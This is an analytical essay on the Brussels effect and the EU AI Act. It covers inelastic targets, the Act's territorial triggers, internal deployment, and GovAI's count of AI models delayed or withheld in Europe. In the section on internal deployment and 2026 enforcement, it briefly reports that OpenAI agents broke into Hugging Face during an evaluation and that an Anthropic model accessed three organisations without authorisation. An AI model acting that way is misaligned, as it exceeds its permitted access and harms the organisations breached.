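# Inelastic targets, the Brussels effect and the EU AI Act: can AI providers leave the European market?

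## What is an inelastic target, and why does the Brussels effect need one?

The Brussels effect is the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, set out the theory in *The Brussels Effect*, a 2012 article in the *Northwestern University Law Review*. A foreign company has to meet European standards to sell in Europe, and it often finds it cheaper or simpler to meet them everywhere. Bradford calls this the de facto Brussels effect, and it results from market forces, without a treaty or the threat of sanctions. A de jure effect can follow when other states enact similar laws, sometimes because companies that already comply lobby their own governments to put domestic rivals under the same rules.

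One condition for the Brussels effect is that the EU regulates "inelastic targets", meaning activities that cannot easily move out of its jurisdiction when the rules tighten. Consumer markets are the standard example. The condition seems to hold for toys, food and chemicals, but it seems less certain for artificial intelligence, which the EU regulates under a general law, the 2024 AI Act. Some AI companies have released models late in Europe or not at all. Whether such a company counts as a target that has moved depends on what "inelastic" means, and the term has more than one meaning.

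### From California to Brussels

Bradford built on the work of the political scientist David Vogel, who described cases in which freer trade led to stricter standards. Critics of globalisation had long expected the opposite, a race to the bottom in which countries cut their standards to attract business. In a passage that Sinopoli and Purnhagen (2016) quote, Vogel wrote of nations "increasingly importing and exporting standards as well as goods". He called this tightening of standards the California effect. California has a large market and tends to adopt strict consumer and environmental rules. A manufacturer that wants to sell there must meet them, and since one production process usually costs less than two, it may build everything to the Californian standard.

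In *Exporting Standards*, a shorter version of the 2012 article, Bradford (2014) credits this literature with an understanding of market size and economies of scale, but argues that it explained little about when the effect does and does not occur, and overlooked inelasticity altogether. So the inelasticity condition is one of her own additions. Her 2020 book on the subject keeps the same structure. Patrin (2021), reviewing the book in *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect*, found a good deal of new evidence but little that changed the basic theory of 2012.

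There are five conditions, and all of them have to hold at once:

1. **Market size.** The jurisdiction needs a consumer market so large and wealthy that foreign companies lose more by staying out than by adjusting to its rules.
2. **Regulatory capacity.** It needs institutions with the expertise to write rules and the power to enforce them, including the power to shut violators out of the market.
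3. **Preference for strict rules.** It must want to use that capacity. Only the most stringent rule can displace the others.
4. **Inelastic targets.** The rules must apply to something that cannot leave.
5. **Non-divisibility.** Keeping different versions of a product or practice for different markets must be legally or technically infeasible, or must cost more than it saves.

### Why it matters that consumers stay put

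Bradford's argument for the inelasticity condition qualifies the ordinary economic theory of regulatory competition. According to this theory, if European standards become too strict, business and investment move to places with lighter rules, and fear of that loss deters the regulator from setting such standards.

Bradford replies that this prediction assumes mobile targets, which can escape a rule by relocating and so can credibly threaten to leave. But European consumers will stay in Europe whatever Brussels decides about the plastic in their children's toys. A toymaker cannot escape the rule by moving its factory to Vietnam and its headquarters to Delaware, because the rule applies to all toys sold in Europe, wherever they are made. The company must either meet the standard or give up the entire European market, and Bradford writes that companies "rarely opt for the latter".

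Most of this argument is close to deduction. If the rule applies to the sale and the buyer stays where she is, the seller cannot avoid it by relocating. But the claim that companies rarely give up the market is a factual one about sellers, and it does not follow from the immobility of buyers. Bradford does not count the companies that stayed or left at this point in the article. Her only support for the claim is her discussion of market size.

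The word "target" also changes meaning. In the theory of regulatory competition it refers to producers, who might flee, while in Bradford's answer it refers to the consumer market, which cannot. Patrin returns to the first meaning when she summarises the condition, writing that companies "cannot simply flee the jurisdiction". Companies can leave, but they would lose their European customers.

### The contrast with capital

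Bradford explains inelastic targets mostly through examples of elastic ones. If the EU harmonised corporate tax at a very high level, she argues, some corporations could incorporate elsewhere. If it taxed financial transactions, traders could move to financial centres outside the EU. Her other examples are the choice of where to incorporate or list shares and the choice of which country's flag a ship sails under.

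In each of these examples, though she leaves this implicit, the regulated party can cut its legal tie to the strict jurisdiction while keeping nearly all of the underlying business. A reflagged ship can carry the same cargo along the same route. A company that incorporates abroad can keep selling to the same people. A trader in Stockholm can buy the same Swedish share through London. By contrast, the legal tie for a seller of consumer goods is the sale itself, so cutting it means losing the revenue.

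Sweden introduced a 0.5% transaction tax on equity trades in 1984 and later extended it to other assets. According to *French transaction tax loophole could prompt tougher European regimes*, an article in the trade publication *Risk*, roughly half of Swedish equity trading moved to London. Bradford's account would lead one to expect this.

But the AMF (2017), France's financial markets regulator, concluded that fears of relocation "would appear overdone" for a tax based on where a security was issued and where the parties reside. Such a tax applies wherever the transaction originates, so moving the trade to another exchange achieves little. The evidence is incomplete, because existing taxes in France and the United Kingdom exempted between 80% and 90% of the stock traded. They covered only transfers of ownership, which left out positions that traders open and close within the day. Still,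 whether a target is elastic seems to depend partly on the event that lawmakers choose to regulate, and not only on whether the target is money or groceries.

Bradford treats the difference between capital and consumers as one of degree. She describes capital as "not perfectly elastic", only much more mobile than consumers, and notes elsewhere in the article that the capital flight people feared from higher corporate taxes has not happened on a large scale. She is readier to distinguish the ability to leave from actually leaving when she discusses capital than when she discusses sellers of consumer goods.

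Bradford applies this contrast to the United States, whose market and regulatory apparatus rival Europe's. Until the 1980s, European firms adjusted to American consumer and environmental standards. Since then the EU has tightened its rules in those fields, while much new American regulation has concerned finance. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford attributes part of the difference in global influence to the fact that the United States regulated capital, which can move elsewhere, while the EU regulated consumer markets and the environment.

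Her main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the American corporate responsibility law that followed Enron's collapse. Many regarded it as the strictest corporate governance standard in the world. Scholars disagree over whether it raised standards abroad or drove foreign companies to list their shares outside the United States, though it should have spread if strictness and market size were enough. A foreign company can avoid the law by dropping its New York listing and still sell its products to Americans, but it can't avoid a product safety rule that way.

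The American history is weaker evidence than it may look, because the United States changed what it regulated at about the same time as it became less willing to adopt strict consumer rules, and either change could explain its declining influence. Strict financial rules also sometimes spread to other countries. Bradford cites work by the political scientist Beth Simmons on bank capital requirements and accounting standards, where countries with lax rules had reason to copy stricter ones to attract foreign investors. Rules there converged upward even though the target was highly mobile. Bradford answers that this happens through a different mechanism, since those countries wanted the benefits of the stricter rule itself, whereas companies under the Brussels effect would usually prefer another rule and comply because staying out of the market costs more.

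### Three questions inside one word

"Inelastic" can mean that users cannot move, that the seller will not leave, or that purchases fall little when compliance makes a product more expensive. In practice, one of these can be true without the others, and Bradford's inelasticity condition covers only whether users can move.

The EU's End-of-life Vehicles Directive regulates toxic heavy metals and recyclable components in cars. Bradford reports that it had an insignificant impact on American manufacturers, who sold virtually no cars to the EU. Japanese and Korean manufacturers, who had a strong presence there, did adjust. European drivers were equally immobile in both cases, but the Japanese and Korean manufacturers had more to lose.

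Bradford puts this example under market size, and that is where her theory deals with the seller's decision. A company will comply, on her account, when the benefits of access to the market outweigh the costs of adjusting to its rules. The costs include the initial redesign, recurring compliance work and any licences or approvals. The benefits depend on how many customers the market holds, how rich they are, and what the company could earn without them. One can write the condition for staying as

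$$V - A > D,$$

where *V* is the profit the company would make in Europe before the costs of adjustment, *A* is those costs, and *D* is the extra profit it could make by redirecting its goods or effort to other markets. An American carmaker with almost no European sales has a *V* near zero, and even a modest *A* is enough to keep it out. For a Japanese manufacturer with a large European business, *V* is big and hard to replace.

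The immobility of consumers affects this calculation only by ensuring that *D* contains no sales to the same Europeans somewhere else. A bank that moves its trading desk to London may keep its Swedish clients, but a carmaker that leaves the European market cannot sell to its European customers in another one. This supports Bradford's argument by making it more expensive to leave, but it doesn't show that leaving is too expensive. A company with small European revenues, heavy compliance costs, or eager buyers elsewhere may rationally leave even though European consumers are immobile.

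The size of the European economy is therefore a rough guide at best. In 2014 Bradford could cite a GDP of about $17 trillion and 500 million consumers. Those totals explain why most large exporters take the EU seriously, but they show little about any one industry. Her more exact measure is the ratio of a company's sales in the regulating market to its sales at home and in third countries. She accepts that producers are likely to forgo the EU where adjustment is costly and they have alternatives.

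Later writers sometimes overlook that sellers can choose whether to supply a market. In *Reconceptualizing the Brussels Effect amidst the looming tech oligarchy*, Ylönen considers how foreign companies and governments might undermine each of the five conditions, but treats two of them, market size and inelastic targets, as practically beyond outsiders' influence. That is surely correct about how many Europeans there are and where they live, but a foreign company directly controls the supply of its own product to them. It can withdraw the product, or threaten to, without changing anything about the European economy.

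The remaining sense is the one economists normally intend. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity people buy divided by the percentage change in price:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\Delta Q / Q}{\Delta P / P}.$$

If a 10% price rise cuts purchases by 5%, the elasticity is −0.5 and economists call demand inelastic. If it cuts purchases by 20%, the elasticity is −2 and demand is elastic. A fall in quality can also reduce purchases, for instance when a company removes a feature to satisfy a rule. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, who applied Bradford's theory to AI in 2022, use elasticity in this sense, but Bradford's passage on inelastic targets does not discuss it. Consumers who never leave Europe can still buy less, switch to a rival or do without. This affects the seller's decision whether to stay, because a company that would lose many customers by passing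 on its compliance costs has a smaller *V*.

Research on transaction taxes distinguishes between trading less and moving trades abroad. Coelho finds no consensus on how strongly trading responds to its cost, and treats the diversion of trades across borders as an additional effect, to be expected as long as some countries don't levy the tax. The distinction matters in Sweden's case, where bond trading dropped by 85% under a tax of only 0.03%, according to *French transaction tax loophole could prompt tougher European regimes*. That drop could mean that traders went abroad, stopped trading, or some of each, and only those who went abroad were mobile in Bradford's sense.

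### Compliance in Europe is not yet a global rule

If the company stays, it follows EU rules for its European sales, and the first four conditions can achieve no more than that. Bradford says the Brussels effect proper begins only when the company decides to apply the European standard to its business worldwide. That decision depends on non-divisibility, which she says in the 2021 interview "does the most analytical work in the theory".

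Sometimes the obstacle to splitting a business is legal. When the EU prohibited General Electric's $42 billion acquisition of Honeywell in 2001, the deal could not go ahead anywhere, although the American authorities had cleared it, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. More often the obstacle is cost. Dow Chemical announced that all its production would conform to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever it sold the product. Some American farmers decided to grow only what the EU had approved, because growing genetically modified crops for the home market and other varieties for Europe would require separate fields, equipment, storage and shipping. A company may also want a single global brand, or may not want to tell its other customers that Europeans get better protection.

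Where it is cheap to split a product or practice by region, companies can comply fully with EU rules in Europe without changing what they do elsewhere. Film distributors, for example, used DVD region codes to set different release dates, content and prices by region. Similarly, employers give their European staff the holidays that European law requires and follow local law elsewhere.

Digital services once seemed to belong in the same category as chemicals. Bradford wrote that Google adjusted its global operations to European privacy standards because it had difficulty isolating its EU data collection. She also warned that this difficulty might not last, because companies that bear the cost of a strict rule everywhere have a reason to develop technology that confines it to one place. Technology that reliably identifies European users lets a company offer them a separate version of a service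 or switch the service off for them.

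## Which AI activities does the AI Act reach, and which can be moved out of its reach?

A company's chance of escaping AI rules depends on what triggers them, as it does with taxes on share trading. Under the AI Act, the trigger is usually supplying AI to someone in the EU.

### What triggers the Act

Article 2 of the EU AI Act lists whom the law applies to. Point (a), one of the two entries that matter most for companies outside Europe, covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. A provider is whoever develops the system or model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, as large language models do. Placing on the market means first making the product available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free.

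Point (c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if someone in the EU uses the output of their AI system. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system professionally, such as a bank that uses one to score loan applicants.

Point (c) applies only to systems, not to models. A model becomes a system once somebody adds further components such as a user interface, as the AI platform Hugging Face explains in its guide *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*. A chatbot is a system, and the language model inside it is a general-purpose model. So when a European company uses text that an American system produced, the system's provider may have duties under the Act, but this use alone does not make the rules for models apply. The rules for importers and distributors don't cover models either, because those roles exist only for systems, as the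 law firm Freshfields notes.

In *EU AI Act*, the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counts two extraterritorial provisions in the Act, which impose duties on foreign companies for actions with effects in the EU. Greenleaf treats this legal reach as separate from Bradford's de facto Brussels effect.

### What a model provider has to do

All providers of general-purpose models must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they trained on. Most must also keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model. A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing the model on the market. The representative keeps the documentation available for the AI Office and answers its requests. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. As a rough test,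 according to the advisory site SAIG, the Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations and it can generate language, audio, images or video.

The Act adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training a model takes more than $10^{25}$ operations. These providers must test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), they must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold, but may argue that it poses no systemic risk despite its size. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Providers of models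 released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as Dipshan notes in *‘General Purpose’ AI Providers Must Now Comply With EU AI Act*.

### Moving the headquarters or the training run

A provider that moves its headquarters abroad keeps the same legal duties, because Article 2 applies regardless of where the provider is established, and must also appoint a representative. The move may make inspections harder. When the AI Office investigates AI systems, its officials can enter only business premises in the EU, so a company without a European office has less for them to inspect.

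The location of the data centre doesn't matter under Article 2 either. A company that trains a model in Texas or Abu Dhabi still takes on the duties when it offers the model to Europeans. The only serious dispute about training abroad concerns copyright.

Copyright law is territorial, so American law generally governs a copy that a company makes on a server in the United States. EU law lets rightsholders opt their works out of text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis that training involves. A developer could therefore train its model in a country where that opt-out has no legal force and then sell the model in Europe.

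Recital 106, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, is meant to prevent providers from avoiding the copyright-policy duty by training their models outside the EU. According to the European Commission's *Recital 106* page, any provider placing a model on the EU market should comply with that duty, wherever the copying for training took place. Freshfields writes that the aim appears to be to prevent a "race to the bottom" in AI training.

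But recitals help to interpret a law and are not binding by themselves. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) points out that Article 53, which contains the copyright duty, does not mention extraterritorial effect. Article 53 requires a policy to comply with *Union* copyright law. If Union law doesn't govern copying in Texas, a policy that doesn't cover such copying might satisfy the requirement.

The conference slides *Copyright and wrong* adopt the opposite reading, that training outside the EU does not exempt a provider from the duty. The duty would then apply to the sale, as toy safety rules do. This reading fits the Act's design better, but it depends on a sentence that legislators left out of the binding text.

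João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, told MLex that lawmakers could delete the recital or the Commission could clarify it in non-binding guidance (*If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality*, 2025). Drafters of the voluntary code of practice for model providers had already removed their references to it. The 2026 amendments to the Act did not change Article 53, so the uncertainty remains.

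The possible gain from training abroad is limited. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* notes that the recital explicitly mentions the duty to have a copyright policy, but not the separate duty to publish a training summary. The summary must cover content copied abroad too, because Article 53 makes no exception for it. Even on the reading most favourable to providers, a company that trains abroad gains only some freedom to ignore European opt-outs. That freedom may matter a lot to a developer short of data, but the other duties still apply.

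### Research, and models that never leave the company

Companies don't need to move research abroad to escape the Act, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, inside the EU as well as outside it. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. It also loses some of its value once a company releases the model in the EU, because the technical documentation must then describe how the company trained and tested it.

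Internal use is harder to classify. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a model or system available only within the company that developed it. A company may use such a model to write software or do research without ever offering it to customers.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's technical report attributed "the broadest confirmed role" to an internal-only research model. Andrš (2026) quotes that report in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* and argues that the Act may cover models that companies never release publicly, and that companies cannot assume it doesn't.

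The text of the AI Act gives some support to the view that the Act covers internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Matteo Pistillo, 2025), an Apollo Research memorandum, sets out four readings of points (a) to (c) of Article 2(1) that would include it. For AI systems, point (a) covers "putting into service" as well as placing on the market, and the definition of putting into service includes a provider's own use in the Union, so a company can put a system into service without having any customers.

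Recital 97 also exempts a company's internal use of its own model only if the internal process is not essential to providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. Using a model to write much of the code for a commercial product might not meet the first condition.

Zhang Ying presents the contrary reading in an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). It combines three definitions:

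- A general-purpose AI model does not include a model in use for research, development or prototyping before its release on the market.
- A provider of a model is someone who places it on the market.
- Placing on the market means first making the model available on the EU market.

Together, these definitions make the duties to document, test and report incidents depend on whether a model is placed on the market, so a company would owe none of them for a test model it never intends to release. Zhang regards this as a gap in the law. Pistillo, who sets out the broader readings, also examines objections based on the exemptions for scientific research and for activity before release.

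For the model duties, the contrary reading fits the articles more closely. Its weakest point is that "research" does not obviously describe a model that does a company's everyday work for months. The conditions in recital 97 also make little sense if all internal use is exempt. But recital 97, like recital 106, is a weak basis for a binding duty that the articles do not contain. The case for coverage is stronger for systems, because the phrase "own use" is in a binding definition.

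In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) takes a position between the two, concluding that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act but that future incidents might not be reportable.

Location could make a legal difference for internal systems. The definition covers own use *in the Union*, so a company that keeps an internal system and its users in California has a defence, which it would lose if it gave its Dublin office access. But the large American developers already do most of this work in the United States, so they would have little to move.

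### Online access, downloads and foreign services

A company that lets people in Madrid use its model through a website or a programming interface places the model on the EU market, even if every server is in Virginia. To move out of the Act's reach, the company has to stop offering the service to people in the EU, usually by geofencing, which means limiting access by the user's apparent location. The Act does not specify how thorough the block must be, or what happens if some people in the EU get around it.

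A developer that releases a model's weights (its trained parameters) for download loses control of them, and hosting the files abroad does not put them outside the Act's reach if Europeans may download and use them. Open-source developers get some exemptions, which narrow in stages, as EuroProspects describes. To qualify, a developer must use a free and open licence and publicly disclose the model's technical components. It then need not supply the technical documentation or appoint a representative, but it must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must meet all of these obligations.

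A developer can also write a licence that excludes the EU. If the exclusion is clear and another company still builds the model into a product for the European market, the Commission's 2025 guidelines say that it will treat that company as the model's provider. The provider's duties then fall on that company instead of the original developer.

The last possibility is to sell a finished result instead of access to the AI. Suppose a Spanish employer sends job applications to a contractor in India, and the contractor's AI system ranks them. The contractor may never have placed its system on the EU market, but the employer uses the ranking in Spain, so the Act still applies under point (c).

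According to Recital 22, this rule is meant to prevent circumvention. The recital refers to output *intended* for use in the EU, whereas Article 2 requires only that the output is used there. If courts follow the recital, the rule would not cover a foreign company whose output turns up in Europe unexpectedly, but it would still cover the contractor in this example.

### What changed in 2026

Recruitment systems like the contractor's count as high-risk, and their providers now have more time to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed most duties for high-risk systems in listed fields such as employment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, the new date is 2 August 2028. Systems that generate synthetic content and were on the market before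 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the rule on marking their output. A new ban also took effect that day on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent, including systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing such material.

The Omnibus did not change the triggers in Article 2(1) or the model duties. It also gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group. To force compliance in those cases, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. For a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, which sells chatbots built on its own models, the amendments brought both delays and more supervision from Brussels.

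The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and require providers to reduce risks. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and a company can be fined just for refusing an information request (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It is less clear whether the Commission can use these powers often, since its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before they took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

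So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and expected providers to have drafted their documentation and appointed a representative by that date. According to Unless' *Model access is a supply chain* (2026), more than thirty companies without a published training summary received questions about copyright.

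In October the Commission confirmed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security and outside evaluation. The requests concerned the OpenAI break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission later asked both companies for more detail, including where the incidents affected the EU.

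The Office could open its first formal cases in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report that Faisal (2026) summarises in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). A formal case could therefore give the first official answer on whether the Act covers models that companies use only internally.

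A ruling for the companies would protect unreleased models, but not models that earn money from European users. A provider of those models gains little by moving its headquarters, servers or training abroad, except possibly an argument about copyright opt-outs. The main lawful way to avoid the duties is not to serve the EU.

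## How often have AI companies delayed or withheld models in the EU, and why?

Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all serve the EU, but each has kept at least one product from Europeans for a time. They have delayed some products, releasing them in the EU later than in the United States, and withheld others, releasing them elsewhere but never in the EU. Of these, only the delayed products eventually have to meet European rules.

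### How companies shut Europeans out

Geofencing usually relies on databases that match blocks of internet addresses to countries, so a service can refuse a request that appears to come from Germany. A virtual private network (VPN) bypasses this check by routing the connection through a server in another country. When OpenAI left the EU and the UK out of the December 2024 launch of its video generator Sora, guides to getting round the block spread online, according to Burke's *Innovation Gap* (2025).

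A company can also check the country of the user's phone number, payment card or app-store account. These are harder to fake, but they show where someone registered, not where she is now. Someone in France with an American bank card may get in, and blocking an app in the app store achieves little if the same service runs in a browser. A company can also go by residence. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply to people who live in the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland or the UK, though a contract can't stop anyone from misstating where they live.

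Some blocks affect only one sales channel. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude models became generally available on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building on AI models, but European enterprises could not deploy them there, according to InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). A European company that buys all its software through Microsoft may therefore lack a model that other Europeans can use.

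To keep an open-weight model out of the EU, the developer has to rely on the licence. Meta's licence terms for Llama 3.2 grant no rights in the multimodal versions, which process images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies based there. The terms make an exception for end users of products that contain the models. A Spanish consumer can therefore use an American app built on such a model, even though a Spanish developer can't lawfully build on it. Anyone who has downloaded the files can also post copies elsewhere. Licence restrictions matter less for Meta's recent work. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta's 2026 model, Muse Spark, has closed weights, and people reach it through Meta's own website and app.

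Geofencing can separate the European market from the rest even if some people get around it. Individuals may use a VPN, but the commercial effect is probably small, because a bank, for example, is unlikely to build its customer service on a model that its supplier refuses to license to it.

### A count of 375 releases

The most systematic evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each model's release dates in the EU and the UK with its US release date, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any gap.

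Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. GovAI counts 68 cases in all and tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation. Nine others seem to have had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready. The remaining three are in neither group.

The two percentages amount to about 41 releases in the EU and 26 in the UK. Since these add up to roughly 68, the total seems to count models twice if they were late in both places. If so, the 56 regulatory cases include some from the UK. The UK could account for at most 28 of them, leaving at least 28 for the EU. Regulation would then have been the main obstacle for between 7% and 11% of EU releases.

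Meta held models back most often, at rates of about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK, so the average across all four companies overstates how often the other three did.

GovAI also asked how often Europeans lacked the best model of the day, as ranked by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Delays never caused this in the UK and caused it once in the EU, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in its web app 71 days late. The delay ended on 14 May 2024, when Anthropic opened its assistant to European web and mobile users (The Irish Times, *Anthropic launches its Claude assistant in Europe*, 2024). Developers in Europe had been able to use the model through its programming interface, or API, from the first day.

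Delays became rarer over the period. GovAI suggests this happened because the companies grew from research groups into businesses with legal departments and more reason to sell widely, and because regulators clarified how data protection law applies to language models.

### Why data protection mattered most

GovAI identifies data protection law as the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies train models on personal data. The GDPR requires companies to have a legal basis for processing such data, and for several years it was unclear what basis would cover training a language model.

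Meta's case shows how this led to withholding. In May 2024 the company sent more than two billion notifications that it would train its AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts unless users filled in an objection form. According to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, Meta paused the plan after Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises it for the EU, objected. Meta then announced that it would withhold its future multimodal models from the EU. According to *Meta Withholds Models From Europe*, it still released the text-only Llama 3.1. Across its data, GovAI also finds greater barriers for images, audio and live video than for text.

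Comparing the EU with the UK helps separate the possible causes, because the UK kept much the same data protection law after leaving the EU but has no AI Act. GovAI attributes the EU's higher rate to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to training. Language may also have contributed, since a model that works only in English is more useful in the UK than in much of the EU. But the EU had about 15 more cases than the UK, and GovAI found only nine cases across the two where the main cause was non-regulatory.

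### How far the count can be trusted

GovAI describes its judgements about causes as tentative, and the report received extensive feedback but no formal peer review. Public sources on a delay often only repeat the company's own explanation. A company that is short of chips, or whose product is not ready, may prefer to blame a regulator, which would inflate the figure of 56. Even when regulation is the primary cause of a delay, it may not be the only one.

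Identifying which law was responsible is even harder. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) associated Meta's delays with the GDPR, OpenAI's with the AI Act, and Apple's with the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. But GovAI finds no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any delay.

OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode lets people hold a spoken conversation with ChatGPT. The AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and lawyers were unsure whether a model that picks up emotion from speech would break the ban. The UK got the feature months before the EU, which gives Taylor Wessing's reading some support. But OpenAI opened it to paying EU users on 22 October 2024 (TechRadar, *Finally, Europe can use ChatGPT Advanced Voice mode without a VPN*), before the ban took effect in February 2025. If fear of the ban had kept the feature out, OpenAI would probably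 have waited for guidance on it, so GovAI's caution seems justified here.

The count also leaves out many of the best-known delays, because it covers only the models of four companies. Apple, which is not among the four, kept Apple Intelligence off European iPhones until the spring of 2025. It cited uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act, which may require it to open those features to competitors' devices. Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries above its search results, are a search engine feature rather than a model. *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* (Jackson, 2025) reports that they reached eight member states nine months after their American launch. Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram took 18 months, and the version that arrived had several restrictions, according to The Decoder's *Meta launches AI assistant in EU with limited features*.

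These waits are much longer than the 71 days for Opus. Products may therefore be delayed more than models, though nobody has counted the features that arrived on time.

The count gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model, and a short delay the same weight as a model never released in the EU. The 11% is therefore a poor measure of how much AI Europeans missed, and an even poorer measure of provider exit, since a company that releases a model two months late is still in the market.

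The study's most serious limit as evidence about the AI Act is timing. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the data end. The study therefore can't establish how companies will respond to the Act once regulators enforce it. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the researchers warned enforcement could create barriers later. The study is better evidence of how companies respond to the GDPR, which regulators already enforce and under which companies usually released their models, either on time or late.

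### Caution or pressure on Brussels

The think tank CEPA reports that many European policymakers believe companies slow their releases to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent. Bill Echikson, a CEPA fellow, told Burke that uncertainty about penalties explains the delays, but that companies may also be "making a political point about overregulation".

Bradford's theory fits these delays better if companies are only waiting until they know how to comply, because the European market still attracts them and the rules still bind them. Delaying in order to change the rules is harder to reconcile with her theory, because companies are then using the threat of exit that she associates with mobile capital.

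Much of the record is consistent with companies acting out of caution. Google postponed its chatbot Bard in 2023 after the Irish regulator raised concerns, and later released it. Meta's pause also followed a specific objection. In the UK, 7% of releases were also late or missing, and companies would have little reason to withhold models there if they mainly wanted to embarrass the EU.

Meta's conduct looks more like an attempt to pressure regulators than the other companies' conduct does. It blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" when it withheld its multimodal model. In September 2024 it drafted an open letter calling for changes in how the EU applies the GDPR, which more than 50 companies signed, and in February 2025 it said it was prepared to take its complaints about EU regulation to the US president. The legal explanation also doesn't fully explain why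 Meta withheld only its multimodal models, since the Irish objection concerned people's posts, which contain text as well as pictures. Still, a company with a real legal problem also has a reason to complain publicly, so lobbying alone doesn't prove that the caution was a pretence.

Consumer and privacy groups dispute that a late product is a loss. Sébastien Pant of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argued that if companies cannot guarantee that their products respect the law, "consumers are not missing out". Věra Jourová, then a European commissioner, accepted that a product might come "one, two months, half a year later than somewhere else". On this view, a delay can show that the law is working, because the company uses the time to change the product. This happened with ChatGPT's advertising, which reached 31 European markets in August 2026, six months after its American pilot.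 Digiday's *OpenAI’s ads business hits Europe at the six month mark* attributes the slower start to the GDPR's consent rules for personalised advertising.

### Refusing the code without leaving

Meta's best-known act of defiance over the AI Act was refusing to sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose final version was published in July 2025. This did not involve withholding anything from the EU. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites Mistral's commitment as a sign of early momentum.

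Meta's refusal to sign the code is weak evidence that it would leave the European market. A company that refuses the code keeps its European users and must still comply with the Act, but has to demonstrate compliance to the AI Office in a less convenient way. Leaving the market would end those duties at the expense of losing the users. Meta had also launched its AI assistant in Europe only a few months before it refused the code.

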